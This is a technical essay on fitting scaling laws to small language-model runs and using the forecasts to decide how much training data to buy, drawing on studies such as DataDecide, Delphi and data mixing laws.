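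Bryant and Liu compared several equations in the same way on published language-model runs. On the Chinchilla runs, the median error for the runs that used the most compute was 1.9% with the repeated-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues, 2.3% with the Chinchilla law and 6.7% with an S-shaped law. A developer with six runs should report separate forecasts from at least two curve shapes that fit within the noise, because averaging them would hide a disagreement that one longer run might settle.

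### What to report

Published work often leaves out what a reader needs to check a fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a quantified law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models. Many did not state how many data points each fit used. Those that did used from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50.

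Li and colleagues propose a checklist covering the equation, the training runs, the collection of scores and the fitting algorithm. For a data purchase, the report should also give the forecast for the amount of data being considered and explain what the forecast's interval includes. A short table is enough to report this for the three-run example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | 1, 4 and 16 billion tokens, one seed each, learning rate fully decayed |
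| Measured losses | 2.40, 2.20, 2.10 |
| Equation and method | Power law with a floor, solved exactly |
| Parameters | E = 2.000, B = 0.400, β = 0.500, with n in billions of tokens |
| Noise | σ = 0.008, taken from other small models |
| Forecast at 256 billion tokens | 2.025, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.96 to 2.07 if the equation is right |
| Other shapes that fit | Exponential, 2.10 |
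| Check on a run left out of the fit | None, since the curve needs all three |

A full report would also identify the model, the validation text and the training settings. With more runs, it should name the penalty, the optimizer, the starting points and any runs left out. The measured losses matter most, because readers can use them to try another equation or solver without training anything. The parameters need enough digits to reproduce the forecast. The simplest check is to recalculate the forecast from the printed values, which would have exposed the rounding of the Chinchilla exponent.

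## How well such forecasts have matched later runs

An interval calculated from a fit assumes that the equation still holds beyond the measured runs, which only a larger run can test. The developer fits the curve to small runs and records the forecast before training the larger model. A close fit to the small runs is a poor substitute for this test. In the experiments by Kricheli and colleagues, the design with a narrow range of tokens-per-parameter ratios gave worse forecasts than the varied design, although it fit its own runs more closely (an average R² of 0.985 compared with 0.953).

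Most published tests are retrospective, meaning that the large runs already exist and the researchers leave them out of the fit. This is much better than no test, but researchers who know the results can still settle on an equation that happens to reproduce them. Publishing the forecast before the run starts (pre-registration) prevents this.

### Loss, ranking and gain

A forecast can be right about the loss, which data source is better, or the size of the gain, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others. The table shows three invented forecasts for a baseline run and a run with a new data source.

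| | Baseline loss | Loss with the source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 2.10 | 2.06 | 0.04 |
| Forecast A | 2.11 | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Forecast B | 2.08 | 2.09 | −0.01 |
| Forecast C | 2.30 | 2.26 | 0.04 |

Forecast A is within 0.5% on both losses and ranks the runs correctly, but it overstates the gain, which is the difference between the two losses, by 50%. Forecast B is within 1.5% on both losses but ranks the runs in the wrong order. Forecast C is off by almost 10% on both losses, but the errors cancel, so its gain is exact. The published tests mostly check the loss or the ranking, although a data buyer mainly needs the gain.

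### Ranking 25 training sets

The most extensive open test of rankings is the Allen Institute for AI's *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on 25 text collections, including C4, Dolma, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, and filtered and mixed versions of them. It used 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, about 100 training tokens per parameter, and three random seeds, though some of the extra seeds for the smaller sizes stopped early. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100-hours, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

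The 25 collections form 300 pairs. In each pair, the winner is the collection whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher accuracy, averaged over three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks in the continuation format. Magnusson and colleagues checked how often they could predict the winner from smaller models. When they ranked the collections by the accuracy of one 150-million-parameter model each, they were right for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size takes 1.9% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run.

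An 80% success rate is an average over easy and hard choices. If the scores at both sizes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of correct choices is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. Under that assumption, the small-model scores would correctly rank two collections 97% of the time when they differ by two standard deviations at the larger size, but only 60% of the time when they differ by a quarter of one. The difference between two good sources is usually closer to the smaller of these gaps.

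Some of the remaining error comes from the results used to check the forecasts. Even at 1 billion parameters, accuracy on most single tasks had a standard deviation between seeds of as much as 2 points for some collections, so some of the official winners probably ranked first by chance. Every collection also used the same learning rate at a given model size, and tuning it separately for each collection might reverse some close results, as Wang and colleagues found in their comparisons.

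The accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models could rank the collections on ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On BoolQ, only partly trained 1-billion-parameter models did better than chance. Magnusson and colleagues trace this to how much scores vary between seeds and how widely they differ between collections. MMLU is easy to predict because its scores vary little between seeds, and ARC-Easy because the collections score so differently on it.

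Replacing accuracy with the average probability of the correct answer most improved predictions from the smallest models. With this score, 0.01% of the target compute, roughly that of the 10-million-parameter run, was enough to choose the better collection in more than 80% of pairs on several benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. When the test models used at least about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy usually predicted the winner better. On two maths benchmarks, neither score ranked the collections much better than chance.

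### Why extrapolation did not improve the rankings

Magnusson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to several model sizes for each collection and ranked the collections by their forecasts. The default method is the two-step one of Bhagia and colleagues in a simpler form. It first predicts the task loss from training compute C,

L(C) = A C^(-α) + E

and then converts the loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The other variants drop the floor, leave out early checkpoints, add an artificial point where zero loss means perfect accuracy (a "helper point"), predict accuracy in a single step, or use separate terms for parameters and tokens. The table gives their average errors on the 1-billion-parameter models after fitting to all 13 smaller sizes.

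| Variant | Relative error | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Default with helper point, later checkpoints only | 5.6% | 2.6 |
| Default with later checkpoints only | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| Default with helper point | 6.0% | 2.8 |
| Default | 6.5% | 3.1 |
| Default without a floor | 6.5% | 3.2 |
| Separate terms for parameters and tokens, single step | 42.8% | 17.4 |
| Compute only, single step | 42.9% | 42.3 |
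| Separate terms for parameters and tokens, two steps | 230.8% | 65.4 |

(One of the two figures for the compute-only single step must be wrong. At accuracies near 50%, an error of 42 points would be a relative error of over 80%.)

Even the good variants are less impressive given that they extrapolated compute by a factor of only 2.3. The largest model in the fit used 43% of the target run's compute, and the 13 smaller runs together used 79%.

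For the same compute, none of the eight variants made more correct choices than ranking the collections at one model size. The compute used for the extra runs explains little of this, because model size falls quickly down the series. Training every size up to 150 million parameters takes only 1.6 times the compute of the 150-million-parameter run alone.

The more likely reason is that extrapolation magnifies noise. In the earlier series of six doublings, a forecast at eight times the largest data amount had an error of 2.6σ, where σ is the noise of one run. Suppose source B is better than source A by 2σ at both the small and the large scale. If we compare one small run of each, B scores better 92% of the time, because the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. If we compare two extrapolated forecasts instead, B scores better only 71% of the time, because their difference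 has a standard deviation of 3.7σ.

Extrapolation is more accurate than comparing the small runs directly when the curves cross by a wide margin. If A leads by 1σ at the small scale and B leads by 4σ at the large one, comparing the small runs favors B 24% of the time, and extrapolating favors it 86% of the time. The DataDecide result therefore depends on how many of the 300 pairs cross. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the 80% success rate that crossovers are fairly rare, but they also report that the measured trends cross often and that real crossovers are hard to distinguish from noise.

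Crossovers may not be rare among a buyer's own sources. The 25 collections are mostly broad web text, and each model was trained from scratch on one collection. Narrow or synthetic sources may run out of new content sooner, as the rephrased medical text seems to have done when filtered text overtook it.

### Whether the single ratio explains the result

DataDecide trains at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, which, according to Kricheli and colleagues, makes it almost impossible to separate the effects of data and model size. They screened 24 published designs with a formula that compares the spread of ratios with the minimum needed, where a score of 1 or more passes. Eleven designs passed, including that of Hoffmann and colleagues at 5.55, while DataDecide scored zero.

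This objection explains little of why extrapolation failed to beat ranking, because six of the eight variants use only compute and don't separate the two effects. At a fixed ratio k, compute is C = 6kN², so A C^(-α) is a constant times N^(-2α). This is the reduced law that Kricheli and colleagues themselves say can be determined from runs at a single ratio. Five of these six variants had errors of about 6% but still didn't rank the collections better than the small runs did.

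The objection applies more directly to the two variants with separate terms, but it can't fully explain even their errors. The target model had nearly the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the runs in the fit (about 85, by the published sizes), so different splits between the two effects should give almost the same forecast for it. An average error of 65 points suggests that the fitting itself failed, with some forecasts probably outside the range of 0% to 100%. The poorly determined split may have made the fitting harder, but the single-step variant that uses only compute has no such split and also failed badly.

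A design can also fail the screening test and still forecast well. The ladder of Bhagia and colleagues scored 0.47 on that test, yet its accuracy forecasts were off by about 4 points on average for models trained on roughly 400 and 600 tokens per parameter, when the ladder's own maximum was 200.

The single ratio does mean that DataDecide can't show how much a model of fixed size would gain from more text.

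### A forecast published in advance

The clearest recent test of a loss forecast comes from Delphi, a series of open models built by Marin, an open project to develop language models, and its partner Open Athena. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a prediction for the largest one before training it. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. At a loss near 2, an error of 0.2% is 0.004, half the standard deviation between seeds in the small models discussed earlier.

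Marin's *About Delphi*, the card for the largest model, lists 24.96 billion parameters, 628 billion tokens and 10^23 FLOPs. The factor of 300 seems to be the ratio of that compute to the largest budget in the fit, 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, rather than to the total compute of the small runs, which must have been higher. The extrapolation in data is much smaller, since 300 times the compute means about 18 times the data when model size and data grow in proportion.

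The training recipe probably explains much of the forecasts' accuracy. Marin adjusts the learning rate for model size and run length by a fixed rule. For length, the rule multiplies the rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This lowers the rate for the largest run to about a fifth of its reference value. Every run also finishes its learning-rate decay. Both measures reduce the distortion that uneven tuning and unfinished runs cause in a fit.

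Marin repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters process each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The finished run had a lower loss, which is a good result for the team but still a forecasting error. If a buyer's forecasts were too high for runs with a new data source but accurate for the baseline, the buyer would turn down data worth buying.

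Neither forecast tests the gain from a data source. The Delphi runs used one data mix, and Marin designed the recipe for models of the best size for their compute. But a buyer usually wants to know what happens when a model of fixed size trains on more or different text.

### How a forecast can succeed when the fit is ambiguous

Mlodozeniec and Frei found ambiguous fits for the Delphi runs, among others. When extrapolated about as far as Delphi's own forecast, curves that fit at least as well as the standard one differed by a factor of 14 or more in the compute needed for a given loss.

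Part of the apparent conflict comes from the units. At this scale, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under the original Chinchilla law, a model like the largest Delphi run would need 14 times the compute to lower its loss by 0.11, or about 5%. An error of 0.2% in loss corresponds to an error of about 9% in compute.

That still leaves a range of about 5% in the loss, far wider than the 0.2% error. If the possible forecasts were spread evenly over that range, one picked at random would land within 0.2% of the result about 8% of the time. Delphi's success is decent evidence that the team's method beat picking at random. But it is only one result, and it doesn't show that the small runs alone ruled out the other curves.

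Forecasts can do better than chance for several reasons. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for the highest and lowest forecasts, and most good fits may lie well inside those limits. Some of the range came from optimization that stopped too early, which a better solver would avoid. A team can also use knowledge that isn't in the runs, for example by rejecting a floor that is implausible for real text.

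In the three-run example from the previous section, the near-optimal fits gave forecasts from 1.96 to 2.07. If a developer had published the best fit's forecast of 2.03 and the later run had matched it, the forecast would have been right, but the three original runs would still have been too few to justify confidence in it. The new run would remove much of the uncertainty, and the developer should add it to the fit before forecasting further.

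A scaling law with the wrong parameters can also produce a correct forecast. When all the runs share one tokens-per-parameter ratio, laws that disagree about the value of more data can forecast a large run at that ratio equally well. Testing the value of more data requires a held-out run that differs from the others in the amount of data but not in model size.

### Carrying a curve over to a new data set

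A developer who already has a good curve for one data set may need fewer runs to forecast another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six data sets, including web text, mathematics and computer code. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different data, and found that the two losses followed

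L₁ ≈ K (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss of the model trained on the familiar data set, and L₁ is the loss of the model trained on the new one. Each model's loss is measured on text like its own training data. E₀ and E₁ are the two loss floors, and K and κ are constants to fit.

Suppose the familiar data set follows the earlier example, with a floor of 1.8 and a loss of 1.914 at 256 billion tokens. If the new data set has K = 1.2, κ = 1.1 and a floor of 1.5, its predicted loss at 256 billion tokens is 1.2 × (1.914 − 1.8)^1.1 + 1.5, or about 1.61. The new curve's data exponent is 1.1 × 0.3, or 0.33. The developer must estimate at most three unknowns (K, κ and E₁) instead of the five in a new two-variable law.

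Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the relationship on six models with 3.3 billion parameters, each trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and found that it extrapolated well. In a separate test with as few as eight models on the new data set, the relationship gave substantially better predictions than a curve fitted to those eight models alone. However, the main curves relied on floors estimated from all 88 models trained on each data set, so a developer with eight runs should not expect the same accuracy.

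The exponent κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 across all pairs of data sets, so even computer code and general web text improved at fairly similar rates. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. Ardalani and colleagues later fitted curves to rewritten text and found data exponents that differed by a factor of at most 1.2, which is broadly consistent with the similar rates found here. The comparison is rough because the two groups fitted different equations, and the unrealistic floors in the filtering experiments make the exponents from those experiments harder to compare.

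This version of the method has a serious limitation for a buyer. Code is more repetitive than prose, so a model trained on code may have a low loss on code without being better at anything the buyer cares about. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore also compared the losses of paired models on the same test questions. This relationship was noisier, but in some cases it predicted a larger model's test loss better than extrapolating the runs on the new data set did. This version is the most relevant to a purchase decision because the buyer can subtract one predicted test loss from the other to estimate the gain.

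The results also depended on the test text. For models trained on web text with little code, each further improvement on web text brought a smaller improvement on code. Even with unlimited web text and model size, the loss on code predicted by the fitted curve could be well above the loss from training on code directly. Adding more of the ordinary mix may therefore be a poor substitute for data from the target domain.

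### How much better data has helped so far

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly measured the improvement from better data. They took a public text collection and a public model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, web pages that a trained classifier selected as useful. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. Because losses on different collections aren't comparable, Patel and Han scored the models on the ten benchmarks that DataDecide uses.

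At a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, meaning that the newer data reached the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Better models gave a gain of 3.7 times. A fixed effect for the data plus a fixed effect for the model explained 88% of the variance in scores, so the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. This is encouraging for a developer who tests data sources on an older model recipe than the one they will eventually use.

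Patel and Han acknowledge that benchmark scores made their results noisier than losses would have, and they trained with several seeds to reduce the noise. A small error in a score can become a large error in an efficiency gain. If ten times the compute raises the average score by 6 points, and the measured difference between two collections is off by 0.9 points, the efficiency gain is off by a factor of 10^(0.9/6), or about 1.4. A measured gain of 12 could then be anywhere from 8.5 to 17. Such errors probably wouldn't overturn the finding that data contributed more than models, but they might change the exact ratio between the two.

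The figure of 12 applies to small models. With 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOPs would train about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Patel and Han suspect that the advantage shrinks for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text more times. Both arguments are plausible, but they are not based on measurements at large scale.

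The advantage of a modern collection over OpenWebText, the oldest one, could grow with compute because OpenWebText is small, even if the advantage of strict filtering over light filtering shrinks. A model trained on 5.8 billion tokens could use OpenWebText without repeating any of it. At 10^23 FLOPs and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a model would need about 64 passes, far beyond the point where repetition stops helping.

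Small runs are unlikely to show whether one collection's advantage over another is growing or shrinking. Suppose two collections have the same loss floor, and the loss above it falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.16 for the older collection and 0.15 for the newer one. A 12-fold efficiency gain at 10^19 FLOPs would then shrink to 6.7-fold at 10^23. Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs, the gain would fall by only 13%, from 13.9-fold to 12-fold, and a 40% error in each measurement would easily hide that change.

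## From a fitted curve to a decision to buy data

With a fitted curve for each data source, a developer can compare how much each would improve the model for the same money. The best source can depend on the budget, because the one that improves the model most on a small budget may not do so on a large one.

### Two sources whose curves cross

Suppose short runs suggest these gains for two sources, in points on a test, with n in billions of tokens:

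G_A(n) = 1.0 n^0.2

G_B(n) = 0.6 n^0.4

The gains are equal when n^0.2 = 1/0.6, so n = (1/0.6)^5, or about 13 billion tokens. If the two sources cost the same per token, A is the better purchase below that amount and B above it. At 100 billion tokens, the gain is 3.8 points from B and 2.5 from A.

The crossover is sensitive to the exponents because their difference is small. It moves to about 30 billion tokens if B's exponent is 0.35, and to about 8 billion if it is 0.45.

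| Purchase (billion tokens) | Gain from A | Gain from B, exponent 0.35 | Exponent 0.40 | Exponent 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 1.71 | 1.99 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.01 | 3.79 | 4.77 |

A is better at 3 billion tokens under all three exponents, and B is better at 100 billion, so a more accurate estimate of the exponent would not change either purchase. The uncertainty affects the choice only between 8 and 30 billion tokens, where the curves are close together. For example, a developer who buys 20 billion tokens of B when its exponent is really 0.35 loses 0.11 points.

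A change in the shape of the curve is a bigger risk. The rephrased medical text seemed to level off, and if B does too, at 1.5 points, buying 100 billion tokens of it leaves the developer a full point worse off than buying A. The range of exponents in the table does not cover that possibility.

### Prices and the cost of training

If B costs p times as much per token as A, the same money buys 1/p as many tokens of B. With these exponents, the crossover then comes at 12.9p² billion tokens of A, so doubling B's price moves it from 13 to 51 billion. Prices can also account for data quality. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which allocates a budget among kinds of training data for AI agents, divides the price of synthetic data by its effectiveness relative to real data, so synthetic data that is half as effective counts as twice as expensive. This works only if the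 effectiveness stays constant, which is doubtful for repetitive text.

The developer also has to decide whether to count training in the price, which depends on whether that training would happen without the purchase. If the new text replaces ordinary text in a run that is already planned, or if training has a separate budget, only the price of the data counts. If the new text makes the run longer, the developer pays for the extra training too. At a 10% share, each source token adds ten training tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at the speed and rent assumed earlier, the extra training costs about $560 per billion source tokens.

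Suppose A costs $140 per billion tokens and B costs $840. The table shows what $50,000 buys under each accounting. (The amounts only illustrate the arithmetic, since short runs can't support a forecast at 357 billion tokens.)

| What the budget covers | Tokens of A (billion) | Gain from A | Tokens of B (billion) | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 357 | 3.24 | 60 | 3.08 |
| Data and training | 71 | 2.35 | 36 | 2.51 |

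Adding the same training cost to both prices makes B twice as expensive as A instead of six times, so B becomes the better purchase.

Ostapenko and colleagues recommend counting only the cost of the data when several models will use it. That is right if each model's training has its own budget. If one budget pays for everything, the cost per token for each of M models is c/M + t, where c is the price of the data per token and t is the cost of training on it. With six models, B's cost per token is only 1.2 times A's, so reuse makes B, the more expensive source, more attractive.

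*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) assumes no reuse at all. It looks for the best fraction R of a training set to rewrite, with a total compute of

C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

where N is the size of the model in training, D the number of training tokens and N_r the size of the model that rewrites. The factor is 4 because the rewriting model spends 2 FLOPs per parameter on reading each token and 2 on writing one. If the two models are equally large and half the text is rewritten, generation adds a third to the training compute. Shared among five models, it would add only 7%, and a larger fraction of rewritten text might be worthwhile.

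Including the cost of training also changes the alternative to buying data, because the same money could pay for a longer run on ordinary text. A gain compares only runs of equal length. In the example, the $1,400 for a billion tokens of B and the training on them would pay for 2.5 times as much training on ordinary text. A developer with a single budget for data and training should compare that longer run with both sources.

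### How much to buy

If each point of improvement is worth v dollars, the developer should keep buying until the next token adds less value than it costs. For a gain of g n^s and a price of c per billion tokens, the best amount is

n = (s g v / c)^(1/(1−s))

With v = $50,000 and c = $1,000, the best purchase of B is 63 billion tokens. It would be 37 billion if the exponent were 0.35 and 114 billion if it were 0.45. A developer who bought 63 billion in either case would lose only about 6% of the net benefit, because near the best amount the value of a little more data almost equals its cost.

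Bryant and Liu apply the same rule to a whole training budget. At the best allocation, the last dollar lowers the loss equally whether it goes to a larger model, more data or longer training. They also show that the best total amount of data doesn't depend on how much a developer already owns, as long as the developer owns less than that total. A developer who already owns 20 billion tokens of B should therefore buy only the remaining 43 billion. A developer who can't say how many dollars a point is worth can use the cost of gaining it another way, such as by training a larger model.

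### When the model must reach a target

A rough curve is much less useful when the model has to reach a fixed score. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, a computer-vision study from Nvidia, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) consider a buyer who has a small data set and wants to reach a target score with as little additional data as possible in a limited number of rounds of collection.

They fitted four curves, each with three unknowns, to the score as a function of the number of images n. The table shows the typical error, in points out of 100, when they fitted the curves to subsets of up to 10% of the data and extrapolated to the rest. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are image-classification data sets, and BDD100K contains driving scenes in which the model labels every pixel.

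| Curve | Formula | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | θ₁n^θ₂ + θ₃ | 39.0 | 34.4 | 23.9 | 9.9 |
| Arctangent | (200/π) arctan(θ₁πn/2 + θ₂) + θ₃ | 8.0 | 13.3 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Logarithm | θ₁ log(n + θ₂) + θ₃ | 32.3 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 9.2 |
| Algebraic root | 100n / (1 + abs(θ₁n)^θ₂)^(1/θ₂) + θ₃ | 33.6 | 26.3 | 60.1 | 5.8 |

Some of these errors come from the design of the runs. The CIFAR fits used five subsets in equal steps from 2% to 10% of the data, which is a narrow range for estimating how a curve bends.

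Small errors in the predicted score caused large errors in the estimated purchase even with much more data. In one ImageNet example, the curves were fitted using 600,000 images, about half of the data set. Reaching the target of 67% accuracy required 900,000, so the correct purchase was 300,000 more. The forecasts of accuracy were off by only 1% to 6%, but the estimates of the data needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images, or 40% to about 100% of the correct purchase. The errors grew this much because, as in the three-run example, the curve is nearly flat near the target.

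For the same reason, the curve with the most accurate forecasts can lead to the worst purchase. The arctangent had the lowest forecast error on ImageNet when fitted to 10% of the data, but its first-round estimate was about 4.5 million images, five times the number needed. The other three curves usually gave estimates that were too low.

To correct this, Mahmood and colleagues aimed for a score slightly above the real target. For each number of rounds, they chose the smallest margin that would have met every target on CIFAR-10, then used it on the other tasks. The next table compares the amount of data collected using the power law with the minimum needed, and shows the lowest ratio across all targets. A ratio below 1 means the buyer missed at least one target.

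| Task | One round | One round with margin | Five rounds | Five rounds with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet | 0.43 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| BDD100K | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes (road maps from camera images) | 0.58 | 24.58 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

They advise buyers to use a margin and to allow for up to five rounds. With both, a buyer using any of the three optimistic curves collected between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data for every target. In a single round, adding the margin led the buyer to collect almost 25 times too much data on nuScenes, probably because the margin was set in points of classification accuracy, and a point meant something quite different on that task's score. A language-model developer should set the margin from earlier purchases for the same model and test.

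### Why buying in rounds works

Each new batch of data allows a longer run, which brings the measurements closer to the amount of data the developer wants to forecast for. In the earlier series of six runs, doubling from 1 to 32 billion tokens, the forecast at 256 billion had an error of 2.6σ, where σ is the noise of one run. Adding a run at 64 billion reduces the error to 1.6σ, and adding another at 128 billion reduces it to 1.0σ. Repeating the six runs takes about as much training as the 64-billion run but reduces the error only to 1.8σ.

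The longer run can also show that the equation is wrong. Four shapes fitted the losses between 4 and 32 billion tokens almost equally well. At 64 billion, the logarithm and the pure power law predict a loss of about 1.95, the power law with a floor predicts 1.97, and the exponential predicts 2.01. These gaps are three to four times the noise, so one run would probably eliminate some of the shapes, which no improvement in the fitting method could do with the original runs.

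The Nvidia experiments somewhat overstate the advantage of buying data in rounds. They simulated each new score by interpolating between existing results, so later rounds added no new noise, and they included no penalty for each round. A real buyer has to wait for each delivery and may miss the discount for buying a whole archive at once.

Even in a single round, a buyer can do better by planning for uncertainty. In a follow-up, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, replaced the fixed margin with a penalty P for missing the target. If f(q) is the probability density of the unknown data requirement at q, the best single purchase satisfies

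c = P f(q)

The buyer stops when another token costs as much as the penalty for missing the target times the chance that this token is the one that reaches it. Suppose the number of tokens needed is normally distributed around 100 billion with a standard deviation of 30 billion, and a billion tokens cost $1,000. A buyer who purchases 100 billion then misses the target half the time. The best purchase is 142 billion tokens if the penalty is $200,000, which leaves an 8% chance of missing the target, and 168 billion if the penalty is $1 million, which lowers that chance to 1%.

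On ImageNet, this method cut the failure rate from 99% to 37% with one round and from 56% to 2% with five. In the five-round cases that succeeded, it spent an average of only 10% more than the minimum. But it needs a reasonable probability distribution for the amount of data required. Mahmood and colleagues obtained theirs by bootstrapping, which is unreliable with a handful of runs. If some plausible curves never reach the target, there is some probability that the amount required is infinite, and buying more data can't remove that risk.

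### A comparison at equal cost

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a crossover measured in dollars. The researchers trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, while a synthetic pair costs 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. They scored each trained model by how often a judge model preferred its answer to a reference answer.

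On helpfulness, most of the benefit of synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then it levelled off. Human data had almost no effect up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never caught up. The crossover point is uncertain because most of the curves have no point between $1,000 and $13,000, and the price of human data comes from a single older project. The synthetic helpfulness data also copied the structure of the data set used for the test, which may have given it an advantage.

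One of the summarization curves is a warning about small pilot purchases. The untrained Qwen-2.5-7B model won 41% of comparisons. After training on $300 of human data it won 20%, and after $1,000 it won 28%. It passed its starting point only at about $7,800 and reached 53% at $15,600. A developer who had stopped after a $1,000 pilot would have concluded that the data was harmful. (Skipping it would still have been the right decision here, since synthetic data did better for a few hundred dollars.)

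### Splitting a budget between sources

A developer can also buy from several sources. Suppose spending c_i on source i gives a gain of a_i + b_i log c_i, and the gains add up. To divide a budget C, the developer maximises

Σ (a_i + b_i log c_i), subject to Σ c_i = C

At the best split, moving a dollar from one source to another makes no difference, so the marginal gain b_i/c_i must equal the same number λ for every source. This gives c_i = b_i/λ. Since the amounts add up to C, λ = Σb_j/C, and

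c_i = C b_i / Σ b_j

If b is 0.5 for one source and 1.0 for another, the rule splits a $90,000 budget into $30,000 for the first and $60,000 for the second. An equal split would lose only 0.085 points, so rough estimates of b are enough. But the rule also allocates money to a source that performs poorly at every amount the budget can buy.

The power laws for A and B avoid that problem but also favour splitting the purchase. At equal prices, the best division of 100 billion tokens is 21 billion of A and 79 billion of B. This gives a total gain of 5.3 points if the gains add, compared with 3.8 from B alone. The mixture still beats B alone as long as A adds at least 19% of the gain it would give on its own.

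If a model instead learns the same things from both sources, and a token of one is always worth a fixed number of tokens of the other, the developer should spend the whole budget on the source with more effective tokens per dollar. Whether to split the budget therefore depends on how much the sources overlap.

### Whether the gains add

Data mixing laws describe how the loss depends on the shares of all sources together. In *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the loss on one kind of text is

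L = c + k exp(Σ t_j r_j)

where r_j is the share of source j, c and k are constants, and a negative t_j means that the source helps. Because the shares are inside one exponential, two helpful sources reduce each other's effect. With k = 1 and t = −2 for both, and other text that has no effect, 10% of either source lowers the loss by 0.18. Using 10% of each lowers it by 0.33, not 0.36.

The experiments don't establish that this shape is better than an additive one. Ye and colleagues also tried an additive formula, with a separate exponential for each source. They fitted both formulas to 24 mixtures of computer code, books and web text, then tested them on eight others. The additive formula was more accurate on code and web text, while the joint formula was more accurate on books. They chose the joint formula because it has fewer constants. When they applied it to five broader domains, most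 had little effect on one another, which suggests that adding gains may often be a tolerable approximation.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include model size N and training tokens D:

L = E + 1 / Σ (C_i h_i^γ_i) + A N^(-α) + B D^(-β)

Here h_i is the share of source i. They call this law "additive" because it adds the effect of the mixture to the effects of size and data. The sources' contributions do not simply add, though, because they share one denominator. A second version lets the best mixture change with scale.

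The capacity-aware mixture law of Li and colleagues helps explain when gains add. It treats each source as a blend of hidden components, such as factual knowledge or reasoning:

L = C + Σ K_i / (q_i^(α_i) M^(β_i))

where q_i is the total share of component i across all the sources and M is the model size. Two sources that supply the same component are substitutes, while sources that supply different components reduce separate terms of the loss. The best mixture also changed with model size, with larger models needing more general knowledge and less maths and code. In a test on a model with 55 billion parameters, the mixture chosen by this law averaged 53.2% on seven benchmarks. The laws of Shukor and colleagues and Ye and colleagues gave 52.6% and 51.9%. Differences this small could partly be noise. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports better mixtures than these two earlier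 laws, using yet another formula.

Some data sources are worth more together than separately. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared 52 open models trained on different mixtures and estimated an interaction for every pair of eight domains. The largest positive interactions were between code and science and between code and maths. A developer with plenty of code might therefore gain more from science text than its separate curve suggests. The models differ in other ways too, so these estimates are associations, but mixtures trained to test them ranked in the predicted order.

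Combining sources can also be worse than choosing one. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data. For nearly every model and task, the mixture did worse than the better single source, whereas it would have beaten both if their gains had added up. On summarization, the Llama model won 52% to 56% of comparisons when trained on the mixtures, 59% when trained on human data alone, and up to 72% when trained on synthetic data alone.

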